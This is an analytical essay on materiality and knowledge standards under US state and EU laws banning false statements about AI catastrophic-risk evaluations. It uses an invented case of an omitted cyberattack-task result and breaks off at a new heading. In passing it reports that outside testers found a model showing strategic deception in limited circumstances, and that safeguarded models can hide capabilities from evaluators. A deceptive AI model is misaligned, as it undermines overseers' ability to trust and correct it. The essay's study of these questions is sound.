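# Materiality and knowledge standards for false statements about AI evaluation results

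## What evaluation reports claim and what a false-statement rule contains

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Companies that build the most capable models run many evaluations before releasing a model. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, including whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. Developers publish the results with the model in a report usually called a system card. They also compare the results with their frontier AI framework, the published rules by which they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A framework typically contains thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards.

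California and New York have passed laws that forbid materially false or misleading statements about these risks, and older laws on fraud, consumer protection and securities may cover some of the same statements. These laws are hard to apply to system cards because the science of evaluation is young. A claim can turn out to be wrong even though its author was careful, and a careless or dishonest author can mislead readers with correct numbers.

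### From a test to a published sentence

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives enough detail to follow one claim from start to finish. Under the framework, a model reaches the critical level for cybersecurity when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. No test measures that directly, so Google worked with an outside party on 50 hacking challenges, 12 of them hard, covering skills such as reconnaissance and tool development. Gemini 3 Pro could run commands and scripts and search the web. It had 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while earlier Gemini models had solved 6.

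That score crossed an "alert threshold", which is set below the critical level to warn that the model may be close to it. The model completed none of Google's 13 newer challenges, which simulate a whole attack. Cybersecurity experts reviewed the results, and the published conclusion was that the model had not reached the critical level.

The account is fairly open, but a reader still has to take a good deal on trust. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out more generally in *Position* that a score is an inference about capability, and that whoever makes that inference already has some theory, often unstated, of what it means to be capable at a task.

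The theory starts with the choice of tasks. Google treats its challenges as a proxy for how much a model would help real attackers, and it concedes that biology evaluations are often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm, especially where hands-on laboratory skill matters. If the tasks are harder than what an attacker needs to do, a dangerous model can fail them all. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed after consulting 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. Its 28 criteria give some idea of how many choices can affect one reported number.

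The tested model may also differ from the released one. Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, and judged from other measurements and limited extra testing that the final version did not differ enough to matter. Safeguards can also affect scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company releases in two forms, and the generally available form has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A low score from a safeguarded model may show only that it refused, and a user who gets around the safeguards would have access to a more capable system than the score suggests.

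The assumption that is hardest for outsiders to see is about elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives some examples. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it on part of a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had previously obtained 0.51 from the same model on the same part. Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable, so effort may not explain the whole gap, but a reader who had seen only the lower score could not have known that the higher one was attainable. Stein-Perlman describes his examples as cherry-picked, because public information does not allow a systematic comparison, so they show that large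 gaps occur but not how common they are.

Scoring rules can change a result just as much. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts. Judgments about individual challenges can have smaller effects. Gemini 3 Pro was credited with solving 11 of 12 hacking challenges, but it solved two of them through a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both without the shortcut, and counted them. Excluding those two would have lowered the score to 9 of 12.

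A score means little until someone compares it with a threshold, and frameworks often define thresholds in words. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they fixed those scores before running the test. In June 2025 Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not explain what result would have changed their conclusions. For example, one OpenAI system had scored 70% on professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI had not stated what score would indicate danger. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, published five months later, Google explains considerably more of its reasoning, though experts still decide the last step.

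A company can word that decision in different ways that are all accurate but leave readers with quite different impressions. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Another company with similar evidence might have written that its model had not been shown to reach the critical level.

Alignment evaluations follow the same steps and, if anything, involve more judgment at the end. They also assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues partly by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. According to the card, Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. A reader checking this argument would also have to check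 the assessment of Fable 5. Outside testers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro found that it had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's own experts still considered severe real-world harm very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at acting unnoticed or at understanding its own situation. Google's reassurance about the model's conduct therefore depends on a claim about its capability, and an error in the capability tests would undermine both.

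### Who relies on the sentence

Regulators use statements about evaluation results to decide whether to investigate or intervene. Customers use them to decide whether to build a model into their own products, and investors use them to estimate a developer's value and risks. The public has little other evidence to rely on. McCaslin and colleagues point out that good evidence protects governments and third parties from being too cautious as well as from not being cautious enough, so an error in either direction does harm.

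Most of these readers cannot repeat the test, because the tasks, the tools and the version of the model without safeguards are often private. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a highly detailed report may not make replication possible. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a published test on weapons could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

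Some outsiders do get access. Google used external testers for Gemini 3 Pro, although its report gives readers Google's summary of their findings. Anthropic began a deeper arrangement in October 2026. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) reports that six METR staff now work with the company's internal tools, and that METR will publish its own risk assessments without an Anthropic veto, though Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand. Regulators can also compel disclosure. That same month, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an Axios source who said the subpoenas demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials. Such investigations usually come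 after something has gone wrong, when customers and investors have already acted on what they read.

### The four parts of the rule

Section 1001 of the US federal criminal code, a much older rule, is a convenient template. It punishes false statements in matters within the federal government's jurisdiction. Under the Sixth Circuit's pattern jury instructions, *False Statements to the United States Government*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant made a statement, that it was false, that it was material, that the defendant acted knowingly and willfully, and that the statement concerned a matter within federal jurisdiction. The last element is particular to this offence. The other four are more general: a statement, its falsity or power to mislead, its materiality, and the speaker's state of mind.

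Under section 1001, a statement may be written or oral, sworn or unsworn, and volunteered or required by law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Statement*. It may also be implied. The Sixth Circuit has upheld a conviction on the basis that a person who used a document asserted the facts that the rules behind it necessarily implied. For a system card, this raises the question of what a score reported alone implies about the effort behind it.

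Falsity is easy to establish when a developer reports 0 successes and the log shows 3. A half-truth is harder to judge because it is literally true but misleads by omission, so a rule that covers only false statements may not reach it. According to the Sixth Circuit commentary, for example, a conviction cannot rest on the answer to an ambiguous question if that answer may be literally correct. Under a rule that also covers misleading statements, the impression the words create matters too.

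A statement is material when it is capable of affecting the decision of the person it is addressed to, though the exact test varies between laws. The materiality requirement keeps typing errors and trivial miscounts out of court.

State of mind is what the speaker knew, suspected or should have known when making the statement. The Sixth Circuit's instructions include part of this in their definition of "false", which means untrue and known by the defendant to be untrue. Anyone comparing legal standards has to separate untruth from knowledge of it, because a statement can be untrue before anyone knows it is.

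There are four main answers to the question of how much the speaker must have known:

- Under a knowing standard, the speaker is liable only if they were aware that the statement was false or misleading.
- Under a recklessness standard, it is enough that the speaker was aware of a serious risk that the statement was false and made it anyway or, in some laws, that the risk was so obvious that the speaker must have seen it.
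- Under a negligence standard, it is enough that the speaker did not take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken.
- Under no-fault liability, the speaker answers for a materially false or misleading statement whatever they knew and however careful they were.

The distinction between knowledge and recklessness is less clear in actual statutes, where it can be partly one of degree. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022), a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, while a reckless person consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". New Jersey's criminal definition of negligence requires a gross departure from reasonable care, and the code expressly separates it from the civil standard, under which an ordinary lapse can be enough.

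### The example report

An invented case makes the standards easier to compare. A developer publishes a system card with the sentence "the model did not complete any of 20 cyberattack tasks and does not have this capability". The developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model completes 20% of the tasks, or 4 of the 20. Another team had earlier tested the model on the same tasks with better tools, and it completed 5.

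The part of the sentence about the 20 tasks correctly records what happened. The rest is an inability claim, a statement that a model cannot do something or cannot do it well enough to matter, and the earlier result contradicts it. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If the model had a true success rate of 20% under the developer's own test conditions, and the tasks were independent of one another, it would fail all 20 only about 1.2% of the time (0.8 to the power of 20). The zero is therefore decent evidence about the model with the weaker tools, but very little evidence about the model with the better ones. The 5 of 20 is a rough measurement, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%, but the measured score of 25% is above the developer's threshold.

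The writer's liability for the sentence may depend on facts that are not in the system card. Three versions of the story have the same published words and the same earlier result, and differ only in the writer's state of mind.

- The author who knew had read the other team's result before publishing, and understood that it contradicted the claim.
- The author who was warned had heard from a colleague that contrary results existed, and published without looking at them.
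- The author who never asked had no warning. A competent evaluator would have checked whether anyone had tested the model with better tools, and this author did not.

The author who was warned is close to the line between recklessness and knowledge. Courts sometimes allow knowledge to be proved by deliberate ignorance, and the Sixth Circuit commentary cites a conviction upheld on evidence that the defendant had deliberately ignored a high probability that a food stamp application contained a material false statement. An email with the figure 5 of 20 in its subject line might be enough to show deliberate ignorance, though a vague remark in a corridor probably would not.

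In a fourth version, there is no earlier result to find. The careful author tests thoroughly with the best tools available and publishes the same sentence. Months later, someone invents a technique that lets the unchanged model complete 12 of the 20 tasks. If "does not have this capability" means that no method known at the time could bring it out, the sentence was true when published. If it means that the capability was absent from the model, the sentence was false when published, although nobody could have known that then.

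## Current laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois have adopted almost identical bans on false statements about catastrophic AI risk. The wording comes from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, demand information from developers and fine them if their answers are wrong.

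The three American laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | California | New York (as amended) | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
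| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 (fines) |
| Who must comply | Frontier developers, with a further duty for large ones | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Statements covered | Any about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also any about following their own framework | As in California | As in California | Information supplied at the Commission's request |
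| State of mind | No mention of knowledge; exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | As in California | As in California | Intention or negligence |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

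### The wording the three states share

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Neither ban applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The bans apply wherever a statement appears, so they could cover a blog post or an interview as well as a system card.

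The ban's subject matter is much narrower, because it is limited to catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Lost share value does not count as property damage. A false claim that a model rarely flatters its users would therefore fall outside the ban, even though alignment evaluations commonly test for flattery.

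It is less clear whether the ban covers the example report's claim that a model completed none of 20 cyberattack tasks and lacks the capability. If the tasks test whether the model can run a whole attack by itself, the claim is quite clearly about catastrophic risk. If they test how much the model helps a human hacker, the developer could reply that the definition covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The second ban might still apply if the developer is large. The developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model completes 4 of the 20 tasks, so claiming to have found no capability could also be a statement about how the company applied its framework. But the sentence does not mention the framework, so a court would have to infer the connection from the rest of the system card.

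All three laws forbid every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but their penalty clauses cover only large developers. A smaller developer that lied about how much its model helps with weapons would break the law but face no fine under it. Other laws may still apply, since all three acts leave existing duties and remedies in place.

The maximum penalty is modest for large developers. A $1 million penalty would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The total could be higher if a court found several violations, but none of the laws specifies how to count them. A company that repeats one false claim in a system card, a press release and a letter to a regulator might have committed one violation or three.

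Customers and investors who relied on a false statement cannot sue under the New York or Illinois act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois act creates no private right of action, and New York's has an express provision to the same effect. SB 53 has no such provision, but it allows only the attorney general to recover the penalty and provides no separate claim for people misled by a false statement.

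### How the wording developed

California lawmakers added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith late in SB 53's passage. Newsom had vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists the exception among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. The other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

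The exception matters because the ban itself contains no word such as "knowingly". Read literally, the ban alone would make a developer liable for any materially false or misleading statement, however carefully it had tested the model. The exception gives careful developers a defence, but the lower penalty also does less to deter careless ones.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in, or about, documents produced under the Act. An amending bill, Assembly Bill 9449, replaced that text with California's ban and exception. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

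The amendment dropped the express mention of omissions but widened the ban in two ways. The first version might not have covered an executive who gave an interviewer a false reassurance unconnected with any of those documents. It also would not have covered the author who never asked about earlier tests, because that author did not know the claim was false. Under the amended version, the developer would have to rely on the exception in both cases.

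Illinois adopted the ban and exception with only small layout changes. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois also restored an audit requirement that California had dropped. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the section of the act that contains the false-statement ban. The auditor may see unredacted versions of published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the work, and the developer must publish the audit report with appropriate redactions.

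An auditor with that access might find the result of 5 out of 20 in the example report, which an outside reader would not. But under the act, auditors judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the whole section, and a general audit may not compare each published score with the underlying logs.

Illinois treats simpler facts more strictly. Large developers must register with the state and give details such as their owners and contact people, and they may have to pay $1,000 a day if they fail to correct false information in the registration. The good-faith exception does not apply to this rule. A company can easily check who owns it, but it may have no certain way to establish that a model lacks a capability.

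### The European rule on requested information

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to request the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. For the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, the documentation includes evaluation results. A request must specify what the Commission wants and why, set a deadline, and state the fines under Article 101. Under that article, the Commission may fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information.

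This clause covers what a developer tells the regulator, not what it says publicly, so the example report could stay on the developer's website indefinitely without breaching it. But if the Commission asked for every result on the 20 tasks and the developer sent only the zero, the answer would be incomplete. The developer would be liable if it had left out the other team's result on purpose, and probably also if nobody had taken reasonable steps to look for it. The careful author would not be liable, because there was no earlier result to send.

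The word "incomplete" makes the European clause stricter about omissions than the American ones. Article 101 also does not require the error to be material, although the Commission must consider the gravity of an infringement when it sets the fine. The possible fines are far larger too. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once a company's worldwide turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

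### What the American texts leave open

No court appears to have applied any of these clauses yet. The New York and Illinois bans do not take effect until January 2027. California's has applied since January 2026, but no ruling on it seems to have been published. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Congress could also displace SB 53 before the courts resolve much, because the law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

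The exception joins good faith and reasonableness with "and", so it most naturally requires both. On that reading, the author who knew about the contrary result does not qualify, for lack of good faith. The author who was warned might persuade a court that they honestly believed the claim, but publishing without looking at the evidence would be hard to call reasonable. The author who never asked was honest but still does not qualify, because a competent evaluator would have checked. Because only the careful author qualifies, the three state laws set something close to a negligence standard, although none of them uses the word "negligence".

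Little in the text suggests that good faith alone is enough, a reading that would exempt the author who never asked and bring the standard much closer to knowledge or recklessness. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes. Its findings include the need for "timely and accurate information", which an exception for honest carelessness would do little to promote.

It is harder to decide whose good faith counts, because the ban applies to the developer, usually a company, while beliefs belong to its employees. In the example report, the author who never asked did not know that another team had obtained 5 out of 20, but that team did. A court could consider only what the people who wrote and approved the sentence believed, or it could treat the company as knowing what its evaluators knew. The choice matters less if the developer must satisfy both halves of the exception,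 because a company that does not ask its evaluators for their results will struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

The laws also do not specify who must prove that the good-faith exception applies. This may decide many cases, since the company holds most of the evidence. SB 53 does specify the burden and standard of proof in its whistleblower provisions. Once an employee has made out a basic case of retaliation, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

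American courts generally place the burden of proof on whoever claims an exemption from a statute. SB 53 fits that approach because it puts the exception in its own paragraph after the bans, so the developer would have to show what it knew and how it tested the model. However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the exception as clarifying what counts as a materially false or misleading statement. If a court treated it as part of that definition, the attorney general would have to prove bad faith or unreasonableness. The enacted wording makes the first reading more likely, though developers could cite the committee's description to argue for the second.

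Each ban applies only when a developer makes a statement, so a company that publishes nothing about a risk does not breach it. A company that reports the zero and leaves out the 5 may breach it, since "misleading" is broad enough to include half-truths. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would expressly forbid developers "to omit a material fact" from a certification about an agreement with a federal agency. SB 315 has no such phrase, which gives developers an argument that its ban excludes omissions, though a fairly weak one, because the two bills concern different documents and SB 315 already covers misleading statements.

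A developer that says nothing about a result may break another rule. All three states require large developers, when they release a new or substantially modified model, to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they conduct under their frameworks, including the results. Failing to publish a compliant report carries the same maximum penalty as a false statement, and the good-faith exception does not apply. If the other team in the example had tested the model as part of such an assessment, leaving out its result might breach this duty even if the published sentence misled nobody, but if the team had been doing ordinary research, the developer could argue that it had no duty to report the result. Smaller developers must publish only basic information, such as a model's release date and intended uses, and can lawfully say nothing about risk.

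Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A gap in a system card may therefore be lawful, and the redacted text should still exist if the attorney general asks for it.

The reporting duty does not deal well with claims that become wrong over time. Months after the careful author published, a new technique let the unchanged model complete 12 of the 20 tasks. The developer had not released a new or modified model, so it owed no new report. The exception is written in the past tense, which suggests a court should judge the original sentence by what the author could have known when writing it. Repeating the sentence after learning of the new result would be a new statement, and it would be hard to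 defend as reasonable. It is uncertain whether a company also makes a new statement by leaving the old system card on its website.

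## When an error in an evaluation report is material

The bans in California, New York and Illinois apply only to statements that are materially false or misleading, and none of them explains how important an error has to be. Courts will probably look to older areas of law, which already have several tests of materiality. The tests differ mainly in whose decision counts and how strongly the error must bear on it. Most of them lead to the same answer about the example report, which omits a result of 5 out of 20, above the developer's threshold of 4. They diverge more if the omitted result is only 2 out of 20.

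### What a reasonable reader would consider important

The usual test for materiality in American securities law comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC Industries and had five nominees on its ten-member board. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending that National acquire all of TSC's assets in exchange for National securities. These included warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The statement reported that an investment bank considered the terms fair, but it omitted a later letter in which the bank valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, below their market price of $5.25. The appeals court calculated that using the lower value cut the premium for holders of TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%.

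Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued. The appeal court ruled in its favour, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard too low, because companies worried about liability would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important when deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information, but a plaintiff need not prove that it would have changed a vote. The Court left the warrants question for trial, partly because the companies had calculated the premium from earlier share prices and got 14% even with the warrants' lower value.

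A reader of the example report learns that the model completed none of the tasks, but not that it completed 5 of them, a quarter of the total, with better tools. A customer deciding how much access to give the model would very likely want to know that, so the omission is material under this test. It might not be material if the developer had already published the second result prominently elsewhere, because that result would then be part of the total mix of information.

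The leading case on the materiality of events that may never happen is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988). Basic began merger talks with Combustion Engineering in September 1976 and publicly denied three times over the next two years that it was negotiating a merger. The Court held that the materiality of such talks depends on how probable the merger is and how significant it would be for the company. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the signs of a probable merger included board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between the principals. On remand, the Sixth Circuit noted in *Levinson v. Basic Incorporated* that some misrepresented facts about merger negotiations are immaterial.

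In the example report, the uncertain event is a serious cyberattack using the model. Suppose a reader who knows only about the zero puts the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack at 0.1%, and would raise it to 0.5% after learning of the 5. The expected loss would rise from $1 million to $5 million a year. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate such probabilities with much confidence. But they show that an apparently small change in probability can matter when the potential damage is large.

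A developer's own conduct may be better evidence of materiality than any calculation, much as a board resolution is for merger talks. If managers reacted to the 5 by ordering new safeguards or calling in outside experts, the developer would struggle to argue later that the result was unimportant.

### Weak signals of a dangerous capability

Matrixx Initiatives sold a cold remedy called Zicam. It received reports that people had lost their sense of smell after using its nasal products, which made up 70% of its product revenue, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Matrixx did not disclose the reports, and shareholders sued. The company argued that the reports could not be material unless they showed a statistically significant risk. Three federal appeals courts had already taken that position in cases about drug companies, according to the National Law Review.

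In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument and allowed the shareholders' claim to proceed, as SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* records. Courts must instead consider the total mix of information. Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test* explains that this includes the source, content and context of the reports and the company's public statements on the subject.

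Requiring statistical significance would produce strange results for evaluations, which often have few tasks. Both teams in the example used the same 20 tasks, and one team's run completed five that the other's did not. If the better tools made no difference, each of those five successes would have been equally likely in either run, and all five would have occurred in the same run about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. A developer could therefore have called the five successes statistically insignificant even though five was above the company's own threshold. With only two such successes, the figure would be 50%.

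A model's success on a task can also be stronger evidence than a report of a side effect. People lose their sense of smell for many reasons, so a few complaints don't establish that the spray was responsible. A verified success shows that the model can do the task at least some of the time. A success through an unintended shortcut, like two of Gemini 3 Pro's, doesn't show this, but a developer can usually spot the shortcut in the transcript.

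The ruling does not make every rumour material. An anonymous post claiming that someone made the model write a working attack, without logs or a description of the method, would add little to the total mix. The same claim from an experienced outside tester who supplied full transcripts could add a great deal, even if it described only one success. Materiality also depends on what the developer has said, because a result that contradicts a flat denial is more important to readers than one that fits a cautious description of the model's abilities.

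### Influence on an official decision

Courts developed a different test for lies told to officials. In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), the government sought to revoke Juozas Kungys's citizenship, partly because he had given a false date and place of birth when he applied for it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a misrepresentation is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the official decision, meaning that it is predictably capable of affecting that decision.

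This test does not require that the truth would probably have changed the outcome. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it would make little difference if there were a 30% chance of the truth prompting an investigation and a 30% chance of the investigation uncovering disqualifying facts. Together, these chances give only a 9% chance that officials would have found the facts. Scalia still concluded that the government had not shown that the false birth details were material, though a majority of the justices did not join that part of his opinion. The details had no bearing on whether Kungys qualified for citizenship, and nobody had shown that the true details would have led officials to facts that did.

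In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the jury, rather than the judge, must decide whether a false statement is material in a criminal trial. Gaudin had arranged federally insured mortgages using inflated appraisals and forms that misstated who was paying the closing costs. The jury must determine what the defendant said and what decision the agency was trying to make, then decide whether the statement was material to that decision.

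Suppose the developer had sent the example sentence to a regulator that was deciding whether to investigate. The omitted 5 contradicts the inability claim and crosses the threshold, so it could easily have influenced the regulator. The omission would be material even if the regulator was understaffed and would probably have done nothing.

The False Claims Act, under which the US government can recover money from people who knowingly submit false claims for payment, defines "material" in nearly the same words. But in *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court gave much more weight to how the government actually behaves. The case concerned a Massachusetts clinic that treated Yarushka Rivera, a teenager who later died of a seizure. According to her parents' complaint, only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed. The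 clinic billed Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, for specific kinds of therapy without disclosing this.

In *Escobar*, the Court called the materiality requirement "demanding" and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply it. A violation is not material just because the government labelled the rule a condition of payment or could have refused to pay. If officials paid in full while actually knowing about the violation, the payment is very strong evidence that the violation was immaterial.

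Judges have since applied this unevenly. Arnold & Porter's *Taking Escobar Seriously* (2019) describes how some courts accept that the truth *might* have affected payment, while others require proof that it *would* have. *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026) still describes the law as unsettled, although courts often consider whether a violation went to the essence of the bargain. In one of its examples, a contractor billed for guards at an airbase in Iraq who had not met the contract's marksmanship standard. The Fourth Circuit thought it common sense that the government would care whether the guards could "shoot straight". The same court found it immaterial that a medical practice had let its corporate registration lapse. Even deliberate falsification may not be material. Hogan Lovells' *The False Claims Act and the Supreme Court* reports a case about altered patient arrival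 times. There was evidence that the defendant knew the times were false, but the Tenth Circuit found no proof that they had affected payment.

These cases would apply most directly to a developer that sells its model to a federal agency. If the agency bought the model to summarise documents and had kept paying for other models with similar hacking scores, the omitted score of 5 might be immaterial even though it exceeds the threshold. If the contract required evidence that the model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, the score would go to the essence of the bargain. Regulators have only just begun to receive this kind of information, so there is little past conduct to examine outside government contracts.

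### An omitted result below the threshold

If the other team had obtained 2 out of 20, the result would have been below the threshold, but the published sentence would have been the same.

| Test | 5 of 20 omitted | 2 of 20 omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Total mix | Material | Probably material, given the flat denial |
| Probability and magnitude | Material | Arguable; it depends how far two successes raise the estimated risk |
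| Natural tendency to influence an official | Material | Probably material to a decision about whether to investigate |
| Recipient's actual behaviour | Depends on the contract and past conduct | Probably immaterial, unless the recipient has acted on similar results |

The 95% confidence interval for a score of 2 runs from about 1% to 32%, so the model's true success rate could be above the 20% threshold. If the true rate were exactly 20%, the model would complete two or fewer tasks about 21% of the time, but it would almost never complete none. Readers who see only the score of 0 will therefore think the evidence of safety is much stronger than it is.

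Whether the omission is material depends largely on the wording of the claim and on which tasks the model completed. Even two verified successes are hard to reconcile with the claim that the model "does not have this capability". If the developer had written only that the model fell short of its threshold, learning about the two successes would change a reader's impression much less. The omission would also matter less if the model had solved the two easiest tasks, which many older models could already do, than if it had solved the two that most resembled a real attack.

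### The narrow and broad views

On a narrow view of materiality, an error matters only if it would have changed a threshold decision. A court applies this view by replacing the false result with the correct one and checking whether the model ends up on the other side of a threshold in the developer's framework. Under this test, omitting the 5 is material and omitting the 2 is not. On a broad view, an error also matters if it noticeably changes a reader's estimate of the risk or their trust in the testing, so both omissions could be material.

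The narrow view is practical because developers can apply the test before they publish, and courts do not have to guess how a hypothetical reader would react to a technical number. It also ties liability to consequences, since crossing a threshold triggers new safeguards. Developers would have less reason to fill system cards with every minor result for fear of leaving something out. False Claims Act decisions that require proof of an effect on payment reflect a similar concern about punishing errors that changed nothing.

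However, the test can treat even large errors as immaterial. A developer could report 0 when the true score was 3, or 5 when it was 19, and neither error would be material because neither crosses the threshold of 4. The test also makes materiality depend partly on chance. A model with a true success rate of 10% would complete an average of 2 tasks in 20, but it would complete 4 or more in about 13% of repeated evaluations.

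Developers also set their own thresholds, often in words rather than numbers, and can revise them. Under the narrow view, a company could therefore reduce its exposure to liability by setting its thresholds higher or making them vaguer. In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court did not let the government's labels settle materiality, and there is even less reason to let the speaker's labels settle it. Many alignment evaluations have no numerical threshold, so it is unclear how the narrow view would apply to a false statement about how often a model deceives its users.

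In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that leaving out National's 34% stake and its five board nominees would have been materially misleading whether or not National controlled TSC. If the people who wrote the statement were unsure about control, they should not have resolved the doubt by hiding facts that so obviously suggested it. Even without control, National had some influence over TSC, which shareholders would want to know about. A developer that is unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold is in a similar position, and a model just below the threshold may still be able to do harm.

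The broad view also risks making every error material, because any mistake might reduce a reader's trust in the testing. The appeal court in *Kungys* reasoned along these lines that if Kungys had given his true birth details in 1954, officials would have noticed the conflict with his earlier visa papers and become suspicious. Scalia replied, again without a majority, that the misrepresented fact itself must matter, and that an inconsistency with an earlier lie is not enough. Similarly, a wrong test date is not material merely because readers who discovered it would think less of the developer. A false claim that testers used the best available tools is different, because the quality of the tools affects how much a score of zero proves.

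With that limit, the broad view fits the law better. Neither the total-mix test nor the natural-tendency test requires that the error changed a decision, and the state bans cover statements about catastrophic risk in general. A crossed threshold is strong evidence that an error is material, but an error can still be material when the result stays below the threshold. The narrow view is most persuasive for the separate ban on large developers making false statements about compliance with their own frameworks. If a developer says only that it followed its framework, and the framework requires nothing for a result of 2 out of 20, omitting that result may not make the statement misleading.

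### Which reader counts

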